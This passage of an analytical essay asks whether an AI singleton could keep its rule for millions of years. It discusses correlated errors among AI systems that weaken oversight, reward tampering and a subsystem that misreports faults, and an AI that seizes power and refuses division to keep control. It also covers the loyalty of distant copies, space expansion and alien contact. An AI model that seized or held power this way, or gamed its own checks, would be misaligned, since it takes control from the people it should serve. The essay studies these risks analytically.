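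If each government has a 1% chance per century of making a ruinous error, ten governments are far safer than one when errors stay local and the survivors rebuild, but about ten times more dangerous when any error destroys everyone. In reality, some errors would stay local and others would spread. If a fraction s of ruinous errors reaches everyone, the ten governments together face roughly a 10 × 1% × s chance of total loss per century, which equals the single ruler's 1% when s is one in ten. More generally, n governments are safer than one if fewer than about one ruinous error in n would spread to all of them.

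This comparison assumes that a singleton is no more careful than a government with rivals. It might be more careful, since nobody could overtake it while it checked its work. If it cut its risk of a ruinous error to 0.1% per century, ten hurried governments would be safer only if fewer than one in a hundred of their ruinous errors spread everywhere.

Concentrated rule also makes results more extreme. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, compares leaders to investment managers who divide a society's wealth between them. All of them make mistakes, and it is hard to tell in advance who will make fewer. With fewer managers, the average return stays the same but varies more. This variation does lasting harm if one bad dictator can push a society below a threshold from which it can't easily recover. Self-destruction is the extreme case, because a singleton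 can't recover from it however good its earlier decisions were.

A society with only a few leaders might choose them more carefully, and Sah agrees that careful selection helps. But he notes that methods of selection change more slowly than the abilities a society needs, and that nobody can fully foresee which abilities it will need. An AI well suited to the century in which it took power could be badly suited to a later one.

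### When one mistake reaches everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would happen if some invention made it easy to destroy civilization. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey, but the urn may also hold a black one, a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

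His main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could try to keep the method secret or confiscate the materials, but other physicists would soon work it out, and glass and metal are everywhere. In his optimistic version, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live under severe surveillance.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, the world can't reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. He counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad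 as the death of 15% of the world's people or a loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

If the hypothesis is true, a world of many independent powers is roughly in the last row of the table. This is a serious argument for a singleton, which could watch everyone and forbid the dangerous technology. But surveillance and bans protect only against inventions that somebody else would misuse. They don't help if the singleton itself develops something that destroys its inventor on the first try.

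Bostrom says that we can invent but cannot un-invent. An AI singleton might be a partial exception, since it could confine risky research to a few isolated copies and delete them along with their results. It would still need to keep some warning so that a later team didn't repeat the work, but a warning precise enough to be useful might also contain most of the information needed to repeat it.

### Ways a ruler could ruin itself

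A dangerous physical experiment is one of the clearest ways a singleton could cause a catastrophe by mistake. In 1954, American physicists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of the lithium inside it would hardly react. A singleton might try experiments at much higher energies, including some that could, in theory, trigger vacuum decay. Suppose its calculations put the chance of disaster at one in a trillion. If there is a one in 10,000 chance that the calculations contain a basic mistake, and a 1% chance of disaster if they do, the real risk is about one in a million. More precise calculations based on the same theory wouldn't reduce that risk much.

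Upgrades are another danger, because they may change every copy at once. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and people had to repair many of them by hand. A singleton that updated all its copies together might have nobody left to make the repairs. It could keep some copies on the old version, but this would not help if a flaw first appeared after it had replaced the last old copy.

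Testing might not provide enough assurance either. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods can't establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. A singleton would need about 43,000 trials without a failure to show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that an upgrade met the limit of 7 in 100,000 calculated earlier for replacements once a century. Each trial would have to cover conditions as varied as those in a century of government. Simulations could make that many trials practical, but only for conditions their designers had thought of.

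An AI could also tamper with its own measure of success, a problem known as wireheading. The word refers to experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate electrodes in their brains, sometimes instead of eating. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* describes a similar problem in Eurisko, an early AI program that rated its own rules by how much they contributed to good results. One rule earned a high rating by listing itself as a contributor to other rules' successes.

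Wireheading, in which an AI tampers with its own reward signal, would not necessarily shorten a singleton's rule. An AI that wanted to keep its reward signal high for as long as possible would have a strong reason to guard its power supply for a trillion years. One that cared only about the signal at each moment might neglect its defences. Omohundro expected a system with a goal about the outside world to try to prevent such tampering, since a false reading doesn't achieve the goal. That is plausible for tampering the system knows about. A more likely problem is that a part of the singleton, such as its reactor inspection unit, gets more resources when it reports fewer faults and gradually stops looking for them.

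A bad philosophical argument could be as dangerous as a bad calculation. A ruler that values resources in strict proportion to their amount should accept a gamble with a 51% chance of doubling everything it has and a 49% chance of losing it all, because the gamble raises the expected total by 2%. It should accept the next such gamble for the same reason. After 20 of them, its expected resources have grown by almost half, but its chance of still existing is about one in 700,000. Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is mistaken. Either way, a singleton that acted on it would probably not last long, even though its goal never changed.

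Copies of a program also share its flaws. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the main and backup guidance units ran the same software. A number grew too large for the space the software allotted it, both units shut down within a tenth of a second of each other, and the rocket was lost. An enemy can also exploit a shared flaw. Forethought names cybersecurity as its main uncertainty about whether a dominant institution could defend itself, because some hacks might cause worldwide damage only where power is highly centralized.

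### Redundant systems that fail together

A singleton could try to avoid shared flaws by having several teams write separate versions of an important program and using the output that most versions agree on. Engineers call this N-version programming. It works best if separately written programs fail on different occasions. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

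Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. After every program had passed 200 trial cases, Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million more. The programs were individually very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 126 expected if failures had been independent. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

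About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four of the students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined all involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher does not obviously explain them. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder and lead different people into the same mistake.

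Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accuse these critics of making inaccurate statements about it. They had originally concluded only that voting may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, though not necessarily useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program good enough to test. Two or more programs failed together 429 times in a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was to use the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Programs written in different languages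 by different companies' models often failed on exactly the same cases.

Voting still reduced failures. A single program failed an average of 387 times in a million cases, while groups of three, deciding by majority, averaged 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419. If the programs had failed independently, though, the groups would have averaged less than one failure in a million cases. Voting removed most of the unusual errors, but errors common to several programs remained. A singleton would probably get a similar benefit from varied designs, but it would be a mistake to estimate its lifespan by multiplying the designs' failure rates together.

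Language models show the same pattern when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports a similar trend across 130 models.

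Shared errors also weaken auditing. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it marked wrong answers as right if it would have made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself. A singleton that checked its systems with other systems trained on much the same data could have the same problem, even if none of them were dishonest.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote among 15 models did worse than the best single model, answering 84.3% of questions correctly compared with 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. A singleton might likewise have an adviser with the right answer and be unable to tell which one it is.

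In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The typical range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. If n forecasters are equally accurate and each pair has error correlation r, the variance of their average error is

r + (1 − r)/n

times the variance for one forecaster. However large n becomes, this never falls below r. At a correlation of 0.77, even a million models would do no better than about 1.3 independent ones. At 0.2, a very large crowd would be worth about five.

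These figures may exaggerate the problem for a future ruler. Some of the agreement on wrong answers could come from questions whose official answer is itself wrong. More accurate models also make fewer mistakes, so they could share a larger proportion of their errors and still fail together less often. Developers today don't usually try to make their models err differently from competitors' models, but a singleton could do this with its advisers by training them on separate data. However, the students' programs suggest that a hard problem can make advisers fail together even if they have nothing else in common, and more copies or more voting won't remove that cause.

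### Whether error correction needs rivals

Fallibilists hold that any belief, however well supported, might be wrong. The philosopher Karl Popper applied this to politics in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He thought that asking who should rule was less useful than asking how to organize institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage. He argued that even a benevolent dictator would have trouble finding out whether his policies worked, because authoritarian rule discourages complaints.

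The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and criticize them, and that no society can avoid new problems. He concludes that a society that suppresses new ideas will eventually face a problem it doesn't know how to solve. This challenges the idea that a singleton could last for millions of years by stagnating.

Together these views suggest an argument against very long rule by one AI. The AI will have some false beliefs that it can't recognize itself. Minds with different assumptions are more likely to notice them, but a singleton decides which minds exist and what they may do. Hanson adds that rulers without outside competition are freer to suppress dissent. Some errors will therefore go uncorrected, and given enough time, one will be fatal.

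Great intelligence is only a partial answer to this argument. A superintelligence would avoid many mistakes that we would make, but it would also attempt things we could not, and it would still find its hardest problems difficult. According to Sah, one reason that adding people doesn't make human organizations infallible is that people distort information as they pass it on. AI copies would have less of this problem because they could share exact records, but a mistaken conclusion would then also reach every copy in its most persuasive form.

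The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that criticism has to come from rival powers. Scientists in one country criticize one another without having armies of their own, so error correction may need only independent critics, and a singleton could have many of them. But Popper also thought the people should be able to remove a bad government without bloodshed. Critics who lack that power can be ignored even when they are right.

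### Diversity inside a singleton

Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain different societies and regional diversity to reduce the danger of going wrong everywhere at once. For example, it could try each new policy or design in one region out of a hundred and wait a century before using it elsewhere. An error that stayed local and showed its effects within that century would damage about 1% of the domain. A singleton could tolerate the delay better than a state with competitors.

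Regional tests don't work for everything. An experiment that could destroy the planet is equally dangerous in any region, and some flaws take longer than a century to appear. Extending every trial to a thousand years would catch more of these flaws, but the singleton could then make only a thousand successive changes in a million years, which might be too few if its circumstances changed quickly.

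The example of one ruler and ten suggests that a central authority could control only the few activities whose errors would reach everyone, such as extreme physics experiments and self-copying machines, and leave regions to make their own mistakes in everything else. A reader commenting on Hanson's post proposes a similar arrangement, in which a world government deals with planet-wide threats and basic rights and leaves almost everything else to others. This seems better than either extreme, as long as the central authority can tell in advance which errors would spread, although its own errors would still reach everyone.

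A hundred regions run by copies of the same AI, or by different AIs trained on the same records, might all make the same mistake in the same decade. To avoid that, the singleton would need regions with different designs, different evidence and perhaps different ways of judging success. But these differences might also lead regions to interpret the goal differently, and natural selection can act on that variation.

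Suppose a singleton has a 1% chance per century of ruin by its own errors, and makes such ruin almost impossible by dividing its domain into ten regions. If each region then has a one in 1,000 chance per century of successfully breaking away, the chance that at least one does is about 1%, so the singleton's expected lifespan hardly changes. The division could still be much better for everyone living there, since their civilization would survive a breakaway, but an AI determined to keep power might refuse it because a breakaway would end the singleton.

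Giving critics real authority creates a similar difficulty. If a council of differently designed AIs can only advise, the ruler can dismiss its warnings, and is most likely to do so when they conflict with the ruler's false beliefs. If the council can veto a dangerous experiment, it becomes part of the decision-making agency, and the ruler and council need a binding way to settle disputes. This arrangement can still be a singleton under Bostrom's definition, which allows a singleton's inhabitants or their representatives to decide its goals and actions. But an AI that seized power on its own would have to create the council voluntarily, before making the mistake the council was needed to prevent.

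## Whether one order can span interstellar distances

An AI singleton that spreads to other stars will inevitably have separate regions, because no message travels faster than light. It will learn of distant events late, and its replies will arrive later still. A question and its answer take a fraction of a second on Earth and about eight hours between Earth and Neptune, which is still short enough for one government to run both places. Between stars, the exchange takes years.

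### What a ruler can decide from far away

A ruler can decide a matter centrally only if the matter can wait for a message to go out and an answer to come back.

| Distance | Time for a question and its answer | Exchanges in a million years | Examples of what could still be central |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest star (4.2 light-years) | 8.5 years | 118,000 | Laws, budgets, upgrades to the AI |
| Nearby stars (50 light-years) | 100 years | 10,000 | Where to settle next, disputes between star systems |
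| Across the Milky Way (100,000 light-years) | 200,000 years | 5 | What the goal means, whether to leave for other galaxies |
| Andromeda galaxy (2.5 million light-years) | 5 million years | None | How to share out resources meant to last billions of years |

Central rule can survive a communication delay of a few years. Spain governed the Philippines for more than 300 years, and for most of that time an exchange of letters with Madrid could take over two years. But a signal travelling at light speed would take about 8.5 years to reach the nearest star and return, and an AI that thinks 50 times as fast as a human, like the one in *AI 2027*, would experience that delay as 425 years.

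Revolts are a harder problem than slow administration. If a governor 10 light-years away rebels, the ruler finds out 10 years later, and forces travelling at half the speed of light need another 20 years to get there. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimate that self-replicating machines, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels, could take the planet Mercury apart in 31 years. The machines would turn it into a Dyson swarm, a cloud of mirrors and collectors that captures most of a star's light. The rebels could therefore gain control of most of a star's output in about the time it takes the ruler's forces to arrive.

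The ruler would have to station loyal forces at each star before any revolt began. Those forces would hold the real power there, and the ruler would have to rely on them to use it as the ruler wanted. It could still inspect and replace forces a few light-years away. But a garrison across the galaxy could stop serving the ruler's aims, rule for 100,000 years and collapse before any news of this reached the capital.

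### Staying compact or spreading out

A singleton could avoid most of this by staying in one solar system, and it would lose little by doing so for a long time. The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, but Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that a civilization that waits a million years before setting out loses about 0.02% of the galaxies it could have reached. The loss rises to about 2% after 100 million years and about 20% after a billion. By his estimate, a year's delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by even one part in 5 billion. An AI that wanted to fill the universe could therefore spend a million years at home testing whether its copies stay loyal.

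This patience makes sense only for a ruler without rivals. Staying compact is also dangerous because a nearby supernova could destroy everything the order has, and its subjects could leave. Armstrong and Sandberg's main result is that leaving may take very few resources.

In their design, fixed machines at home launch the probes, so each probe carries only the fuel it needs to slow down on arrival. The payload is a 30-gram device that can build copies of itself and, eventually, whole factories. A version powered by nuclear fusion weighs 15 tonnes at launch and travels at 80% of the speed of light. Sending two of these to each of about 760 million galaxies would take six hours of the Sun's output, if the swarm turned a third of the sunlight into useful power and the launchers were 50% efficient. With a 500-tonne payload, their upper limit, the same project would take about 11,400 years.

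Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust the most vulnerable part of the design. They plan to send 40 of their fastest probes, which travel at 99% of the speed of light, to each galaxy because dust grains would destroy most of them. The number needed grows exponentially with dust density. With ten times as much dust, getting one probe safely to the farthest galaxies would take more than 700 trillion launches, and leaving our small group of galaxies would become difficult. The six-hour estimate could therefore be wrong by an enormous factor, although interstellar travel within the Milky Way depends much less on it.

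If the estimate is roughly right, a singleton that wants to stay at home could struggle to stop others from leaving. Launching one fusion probe takes about 14 millionths of a second of the swarm's output, so a faction that controlled one millionth of the swarm could launch one in about 14 seconds. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that fugitives who left fast enough for the edge of the reachable universe could never be caught, because the expansion of space would carry their destination out of range. They suggest that a dominant group might respond by sending "police probes" to every galaxy first, only to keep others from using the galaxies.

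I think guarding the launchers at home would usually be safer than sending out police probes. The probes would have to be intelligent, well armed, and able to build whatever they needed from local materials. The ruler could not supervise them, so each one could become the rival it was supposed to prevent. A ruler confident enough in its copies to send out a billion of them could probably also stop a small faction from using a launcher. However, guarding the launchers does nothing about civilizations that begin elsewhere.

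### Hanson's race to the frontier

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, describes what happens if nobody coordinates the spread. He pictures colonists who land at an "oasis", such as a star, build up resources there and send out "seeds" to settle the next ones. His argument needs several assumptions:

- The colonists' values differ or can change, and each colony can act on its own.
- An unclaimed oasis belongs to whoever reaches it first, because nobody can enforce property rights against ships that travel at a large fraction of the speed of light.
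- Technology no longer improves.
- Each hop is short compared with the whole journey, so there are very many generations of colonies.

Suppose a colony has R units of resources left after building its launcher, each seed costs C units, and A seeds must leave for one to survive the trip. The average number of surviving successors per colony is then

G = R/(C × A).

If G were 100 at the front of the expansion, some colonists could do better by launching sooner, with fewer resources, or by putting more resources into faster seeds. They would have fewer successors, but as long as they had more than one each, their line would grow and pull ahead. Their descendants would then make up the front and face the same choice. This stops only when G has fallen to 1. On average, one seed from each oasis then survives, and all the spare resources have gone into speed.

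Colonies that fall behind inherit the same priorities, so they hurry to catch up instead of building anything that lasts. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. In such a race, a colony that waited for orders from a distant capital would soon fall behind. Even if a singleton sent out the first ships, the frontier might eventually belong to colonies that had stopped obeying it.

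Hanson acknowledges that his model leaves out coordination among colonies. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he writes that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. A singleton would start with that coordination, so the model applies to it only if the coordination later fails.

Carl Shulman argues that colonists with other values would spread almost as fast as those who care only about spreading. They could race as hard as anyone until they reached the last available galaxies, and only then turn to what they value. Until then, they would only need to carry a few extra instructions. A probe already needs a huge store of data for navigation and manufacturing, and the instructions might enlarge that store by one part in a billion. Since data storage is a small part of the probe, they might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. Over 10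 billion light-years, the colonists would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year, far less than the differences luck would produce.

Even a tiny disadvantage would decide a race that never ended, but the expansion of the universe limits how far anyone can go. Burning resources also gains a colony less as the race nears its end. Once few unclaimed galaxies remain, dismantling a star to send out one more ship will probably gain nothing, and patient colonists can stop sooner.

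Shulman's argument seems to answer Hanson's claim that speed must crowd out every other value, by assuming that the colonists keep their values throughout the race. Hanson assumes they don't. Shulman relies on digital error correction, but that can't prevent values from changing as the colonists learn. The colonists would also need to be able to defend what they had saved against later arrivals.

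The number of generations matters more than the size of the probe's memory. Colonists who cross the Milky Way in hops of 10 light-years go through about 10,000 generations, and the one-in-a-trillion variant with a 1% advantage described earlier takes over in about 2,800. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes fly directly to their targets, so they could settle every star within reach in two or three generations, and the same variant's share would grow by only about 3% of its starting value. Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that their kind of expansion would be easier to control centrally. *Space races*, a related paper on how to settle the universe quickly, cautions that such a plan is not optimized for speed and that competition within the civilization might lead to different strategies. A singleton could still choose direct flights if it had no competitors when the ships left.

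### When separated branches meet

If the ruler can't send orders in time, it could send its goal instead. Every ship would carry the same goal, an archived copy of the original AI, and a procedure for settling disputes that everyone agreed to before departure. An 80,000 Hours interview about Anders Sandberg's work includes the similar idea that people will eventually be too dispersed to coordinate, so they might want to settle some things beforehand that should hold for all their descendants.

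Suppose the singleton's goal is for life to last as long as possible, and it sends two expeditions to opposite ends of the Milky Way. It instructs them that if they disagree when they meet again, they must restore the original AI from the archive, present their cases to it and obey its ruling. They meet after a million years.

Their first disagreement is about facts. One branch has been taking stars apart to save their hydrogen for later, and the other has found that such stores eventually explode. The procedure should work well in this case because both branches want the same outcome, so each benefits from finding out if it is wrong. They can compare measurements, repeat the experiment and perhaps agree without a ruling.

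Their second disagreement is about what "life" means. Hundreds of thousands of years ago, the first branch decided that self-repairing machines are alive, and it let its plants and animals die out to save energy. The second branch thinks this is the disaster they were sent to prevent. New measurements won't settle the question, and the original AI may never have considered it. Forethought's method of briefing several restored copies in different ways could help, but each briefing would come from a party to the dispute. If the copies still agreed, both branches would have good reason to accept the result. Otherwise they would need a tie-breaking rule set before they left. A vote of all running copies would be a poor rule, because it would favour whichever branch had made more of them.

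The third problem is trust. The branches can compare their archives bit by bit to confirm that neither has altered the stored goal, but this doesn't show that the AIs in charge still follow it. A branch whose goal has drifted has a motive to invent evidence or ignore the ruling, and no higher power can make it comply. The procedure can settle honest disagreements between loyal branches but offers little protection against a disloyal one.

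The branches could reduce all these problems by staying in touch. Messages take a long time to cross the galaxy, but they can contain a great deal. If each branch continually broadcast everything it learned, the other would be missing only the last 100,000 years of that knowledge when they met, instead of a million years' worth. If the first branch had waited for a reply, the second could have objected to the new definition of life before the last animals died.

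However, broadcasts can also spread mistakes. Ord warns that while settlements remain in contact, problems of ideology or war in one place could spread to others and cause a disaster across a large region. Forethought suggests that a single institution could shield its decision-makers from troublesome arguments, but separate branches would find it hard to do this for one another. Each branch would have to recognize that an argument was dangerous before passing it on, and by then the branch might already be persuaded.

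A simpler agreement might be more reliable. Before leaving, the branches could divide the galaxy along a fixed border and promise never to cross it. Checking whether a ship has crossed a border is much easier than checking whether a mind still has the right values, and the branches would not need to agree about what life is. But a treaty that only draws a border would bring peace without making the branches a singleton.

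### When the universe cuts the parts off

The universe is expanding, and the standard cosmological model implies that the expansion will keep accelerating. Eventually, distances between galaxies that aren't bound together by gravity will double about every 12 billion years. Light sent toward a distant enough galaxy will never arrive, because the remaining distance will grow faster than the light can cross it.

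According to Ord, a signal that left Earth today could reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light-years away. There are about 20 billion of these galaxies, and about three of them pass out of reach every year. Even a ship travelling at the speed of light could go only half that far and still send a report home. A sphere with half the radius has an eighth of the volume, so an AI that tried to claim every reachable galaxy would never hear back from about seven-eighths of them.

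Gravity holds the Milky Way, Andromeda and about 50 smaller galaxies together in the Local Group, and other galaxies belong to similar groups and clusters. Ord estimates that in about 150 billion years, no group will be able to reach any other. He calls the time before this the era of connection and the time after it the era of isolation. Neighbouring groups could still exchange hundreds of questions and answers before contact ends, which might be enough to keep their goals roughly aligned until then.

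These figures depend on the acceleration continuing. Ord notes that this is not settled, and that a replacement for the standard model might have no such limits. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, an earlier analysis with similarly bleak conclusions about observation in the far future, mentions that even in an accelerating universe, strong gravitational effects might let information cross boundaries that look permanent. Planning a government around either possibility would be unwise.

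### One singleton or many

Once groups of galaxies can never affect one another again, each group has its own singleton under Bostrom's definition, because no agency can stop threats in a place it can't affect. One singleton would then become many even without a revolt, a change of goal or any other failure.

The definition also suggests that this happens before the last message gets through. To stop a new threat in another group, the ruler must hear about it and respond, so light must have time to travel both ways. Because distances will double about every 12 billion years, two-way contact ends roughly 12 billion years before one-way messages do. During that period, the ruler could still send instructions, but it could never react to anything that happened there after the period began. Its former governors would be free to ignore it, although they might keep obeying out of loyalty to the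 goal.

The groups can therefore keep the same goals after they lose a common command. A goal can survive without messages from a capital if local copies of the AI preserve it and still pursue it, and these copies could last in each group for as long as the group has usable energy. People living in one of these groups might notice no difference when contact with the others ended, since the same kind of AI would still rule them and have no rival within reach.

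Isolation could even make it more likely that the goal survives somewhere. Ord points out that a disaster in one group could no longer spread to the rest. If a million isolated groups each had an independent 1% chance of still pursuing the original goal after a trillion years, about 10,000 of them would probably be doing so. But the groups would not be fully independent, because they could all inherit a flaw in the software that the first ships carried, and a group that discovered it after losing contact could not warn the others.

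## Meeting alien civilizations or other AI singletons

An AI that ruled every place it could reach might eventually meet a power that developed elsewhere. Forethought makes an exception to its argument for lock-in here, because alien civilizations could be at least as strong as the dominant institution when it first encounters them. The institution's surveillance protects it from its own subjects, but would not have reached a civilization that started in another galaxy, perhaps a billion years earlier.

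Contact would end a singleton even if nobody attacked, because a singleton, by Bostrom's definition, has no rival within reach. The AI could keep its goal and all its territory and lose only its monopoly on power.

An AI might well rule the alien civilization too. Machines should tolerate long journeys through space better than animals do, and an AI that had killed its makers could still spread across their galaxy. Contact may therefore be between two AI singletons, neither of which has ever dealt with an equal.

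### How the grabby aliens model works

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates when expanding civilizations would meet. It calls a civilization "grabby" if it spreads in every direction at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it occupies, and lasts until another grabby civilization displaces it. The model is the same whether a civilization is run by animals or by an AI.

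The grabby civilizations model is meant to explain why humans appeared so early. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, but about 95% of stars outlast the Sun, and some will shine for trillions of years. If planets around those stars can support advanced life, most civilizations should appear in the far future. Hanson and colleagues suggest that grabby civilizations will soon occupy nearly all of space, so a civilization that sees no others in the sky, like ours, has to appear before then.

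The model's three parameters are a power, an overall rate and a speed. The power describes how the chance of a civilization appearing rises with time. If evolution must complete n hard steps, each of which usually takes far longer than a planet stays habitable, the chance of completing them all by time t is proportional to tⁿ. With six steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64. Cancer researchers use the same mathematics, because a cell must acquire several unlikely mutations before it becomes a tumour.

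On the rare planets where every hard step succeeds in time, the steps tend to be evenly spaced, with about the same amount of time left after the last one. Earth had a window of about 5.4 billion years. Life appeared roughly 0.4 billion years into it, which suggests 12 or 13 hard steps. Complex life can survive on Earth for another 1.1 billion years, which suggests about 4. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as their middle estimate of the power and consider 3 to 12 plausible.

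They set the overall rate by treating today as a typical date for a grabby civilization to begin. They argue this is reasonable even if humans never expand. Similarly, someone on a strange planet could estimate its gravity from how high they could probably jump, without jumping.

Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilizations spread at more than half the speed of light, because nobody has seen huge altered regions in the sky, although the model implies that these civilizations already control 40% to 50% of the universe. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, a civilization that started a billion light-years away and spread at 10% of the speed of light would be visible from Earth for 9 billion years before it arrived. At 90%, it would be visible for only about 110 million years. If grabby civilizations are fast, most observers they have not yet reached will see no sign of them.

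### When contact would come

Hanson and colleagues simulated many such universes. The table shows the time from a grabby civilization's start to its first meeting with another in two of their scenarios.

| Scenario | 1% have met another after | 25% after | 75% after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the speed of light, power of 6 | 19 million years | 490 million years | 2.2 billion years |
| Three-quarters of the speed of light, power of 12 | 6 million years | 190 million years | 880 million years |

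If this is right, aliens would pose almost no danger to an AI singleton in its first million years, but an expanding AI would almost certainly meet an alien civilization long before it had ruled for a trillion years. The figures in the table fit a roughly constant chance of meeting one each year, about 6 in 10 billion in the first scenario and 16 in 10 billion in the second. At either rate, an AI would have less than a 2% chance of meeting anyone in its first 10 million years, so getting through that period without an encounter would be very little evidence about the next billion years.

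An AI that stayed in one solar system would meet aliens later, because only the aliens would be travelling. In the model, it would wait at least twice as long. But it would then have the resources of only one star when it met them, while a typical grabby civilization ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.

Small neighbours seem less likely than large ones. At the middle estimate of the power, we should expect even one other civilization ever to have existed in the Milky Way only if more than 10,000 civilizations stay quiet for every one that becomes grabby. An AI spreading through this galaxy would probably find it empty, and the first alien civilization or AI it met would probably have already spread across many galaxies.

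### Other models and objections

S. Jay Olson built earlier models of this kind, starting with *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014). *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) models expanding civilizations as spheres that appear at random and grow, like bubbles in boiling water. The two main parameters are how fast they expand and how often they appear. If X is the average number that started early enough and near enough to have reached a given place, the chance that none has is e^(−X). About 37% of space is still unreached when X is 1, and less than 1% when X is 5.

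These models don't depend on hard steps, but they share other simplifications. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) assumes that matter is spread evenly and that all expanding civilizations behave alike. It also allows that such civilizations may be impossible to observe or may not exist.

*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) uses an even simpler model, with a launch rate, an expansion speed and an earliest start date. If expansion could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and spread at 10% of the speed of light, launches from one galaxy in a million would have been enough to fill half the universe by now. Near the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion would be enough, because each expansion would reach about ten times as far and fill about a thousand times the volume. Even extremely rare expansion could therefore matter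 to an AI that planned to last for billions of years.

Kipping chose a simple model partly because Mills and colleagues (2025) have challenged the hard-steps account of evolution. Complex life may instead have had to wait for slow changes to the planet, such as a build-up of oxygen. That wait, rather than a series of improbable events, would then explain why complex life arrived late on Earth. With fewer hard steps, humans look less early, and Hanson and colleagues' model predicts a longer wait for contact. The case for the model also weakens if planets around small, long-lived stars are nearly all uninhabitable. Hanson and colleagues reply that this objection assumes advanced life must follow a path much like Earth's, when it might also arise in other settings, such as ocean worlds.

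Another objection is that expansion may be hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the absence of conspicuous galactic civilizations does not rule out quiet expansion by machines. Hanson and colleagues accept that if regions altered by civilizations look only slightly different, we can no longer infer from the empty sky that expansion is fast. Contact could then come later than they predict, but without any warning from astronomical observations.

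### Whether anyone else exists

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) gives a reason to doubt that there is anyone to meet. The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the enormous number of stars and the lack of any sign of aliens. People usually present it with the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations by multiplying factors such as the fraction of habitable planets where life begins. Sandberg and colleagues think the paradox arises because people use a single best guess for each factor.

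In their simplified example, nine factors could each lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Multiplying the best guesses of 0.1 for each gives one civilization per billion stars. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if the calculation draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because a few low values are enough to make civilizations extremely rare.

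The real uncertainty is much larger, mainly because nobody knows how easily life begins. Using their own judgment of each factor, Sandberg and colleagues calculate a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. The failure to find aliens raises the first to between 53% and 99.6% and the second to between 39% and 85%. The highest figures come from the absence of any interstellar settlement.

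These figures describe civilizations that exist now. A singleton that lasted for billions of years could also meet civilizations that appear later, as most do in the grabby model. Still, if civilizations are rare because life rarely begins, the later ones should be rare too.

When we combine this uncertainty with the grabby model, the answer depends on what we infer from our own existence. The self-indication assumption gives more weight to possible universes with more observers in our position. Kipping points out that the number of such observers rises as civilizations become more common, then falls once expansion takes up too much of the available room. If galaxies launch expansions at a rate λ, the number of observers is proportional to λe^(−kλ), where k is a constant. This number is highest when expanding civilizations have filled about 63% of the universe. Under this assumption, another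 civilization is almost certainly on its way to us.

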